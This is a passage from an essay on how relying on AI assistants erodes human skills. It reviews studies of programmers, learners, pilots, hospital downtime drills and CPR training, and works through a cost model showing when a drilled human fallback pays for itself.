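| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
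| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to find or check errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who learned more may have been more curious to begin with. Still, the programmers who had the assistant write everything finished only a few minutes faster than those who asked it about concepts, and they scored far lower.

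Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger experiments, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people solved twelve fraction problems, and some of them had an assistant built on GPT-5 that already had the answers. They lost access to it without warning before three final problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of those, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone, and they skipped nearly twice as many.

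Much of that gap may have arisen because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This removed many weak participants from the unassisted group but few from the assisted group, since the assistant could supply the answers. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues selected people with a test before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

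The losses were concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the unassisted group's 77%. People again chose their own approach, so the comparison can't prove that hints are harmless. Nobody earned more for correct answers, and people might persist longer when a job or a patient depends on the result. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a similar pattern.

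These sessions lasted minutes, but engineers may use an assistant for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that existing data cannot show whether AI is eroding skill development across a population. Records of AI use show which tasks people complete but not what they could do alone, and experiments measure that ability only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. An AI company could run this study on its own new staff fairly cheaply.

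### Practice and drills

Airlines have had longer than anyone to look for remedies. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged them since 2013 to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to give pilots simulator training in recovering from stalls, coping with unreliable speed readings and flying departures and arrivals manually. The finding that recent practice predicts precision supports this approach, but it doesn't show how many accidents the training has prevented.

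Practice can be too predictable to prepare people for surprises. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies covered in their regular training. The pilots responded well when each emergency arrived in the usual way. When the same emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. They had practised the responses but not how to recognise when to use them.

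Varied training seems to help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) trained ten pilots with predictable simulator exercises and another ten with unpredictable ones. The second group did better in a surprise test. The experiment was small, but it measured the ability to handle surprises, which people need if they are to serve as a fallback.

Hospitals hold downtime drills, in which staff practise working without electronic records. They use paper forms, carry laboratory results by hand and later enter everything into the computer. Staff also use these procedures in real outages. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014), in *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity*, surveyed 50 American health institutions and found that 70% had had an unplanned outage of more than eight hours within three years.

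People don't always follow the procedures they have. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, studied 76 safety reports connected with outages of electronic health records. In nearly half, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or the hospital had none. This is a reason to hold drills, but the study didn't compare hospitals that hold them with hospitals that don't, so it is only weak evidence that these popular drills protect patients.

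A trial of CPR training gives better evidence on how often to practise. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned health workers to practise chest compressions and breaths on a manikin at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised yearly. Judging a safety test is a very different skill, so the right interval may differ too. But an annual exercise is probably too rare for any skill that people don't otherwise use.

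A useful drill for an AI company would resemble a small release decision. Once a month, a few engineers could take an old model, write tests for it, grade the answers and report their findings, all without using AI. The organisers could choose a model with a fault they already know about and leave an obvious kind of test off the list, to learn whether the engineers can still do the hard part, spotting what is missing. New staff should take part early, before they get used to reading code that a model wrote.

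The organisers should disable the assistant instead of asking people not to use it. In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After an explicit warning, about a quarter still did.

### What is a fallback worth?

Suppose a fallback costs $2 million a year and would prevent a $100 million loss if the company ever needed it. It pays for itself on average if the chance of needing it in any year is above 2%, because 2% of $100 million is $2 million. But if skills have decayed and the fallback is only 60% effective, it prevents only $60 million of the loss, and the chance has to be above about 3.3%.

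In general, if the fallback costs *c* a year, the loss is *L* and the fallback prevents a share *e* of it, the yearly chance has to exceed:

*c*/(*e* × *L*)

| State of the fallback | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Pays if the yearly chance of needing it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully effective | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 79% effective | 2 | 79 | 2.5% |
| 60% effective, without drills | 2 | 60 | 3.3% |
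| 90% effective, with drills costing 0.5 | 2.5 | 90 | 2.8% |
| 20% effective | 2 | 20 | 10% |

The 79% figure is the Polish doctors' later detection rate as a share of their earlier one. Using it here assumes, pessimistically, that AI caused the whole decline. The other figures are invented.

Drills can determine whether the fallback is worth having. If the yearly chance is 3%, a fallback without drills prevents an average loss of 1.8 a year and costs 2, while one with drills prevents 2.7 and costs 2.5. A company that cut the drills to save money would be left with a fallback that costs more than it saves, and might then cite that as a reason to close it.

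The yearly chance of needing the fallback is usually the hardest number to find. Hospitals can estimate it well for their electronic records. If 70% of hospitals have a long outage within three years, the chance is about a third in any one year, far above every threshold in the table. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI company will have to stop trusting its own model. At 3% a year, there is a 74% chance that the company will go ten years without needing the fallback. Managers who judge the fallback by how often it has been used would probably close it during that time.

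Sharing a fallback team is cheaper, but the team can't help everyone if their AI systems fail at the same time. Suppose ten hospitals share a team that can help one hospital at a time. If their AI systems fail separately, the team is worth its cost when each hospital's yearly chance of failure is above roughly 0.2%. If all ten use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the team can help only one hospital while the other nine rely on whatever their own staff can still do, and the threshold returns to 2%.
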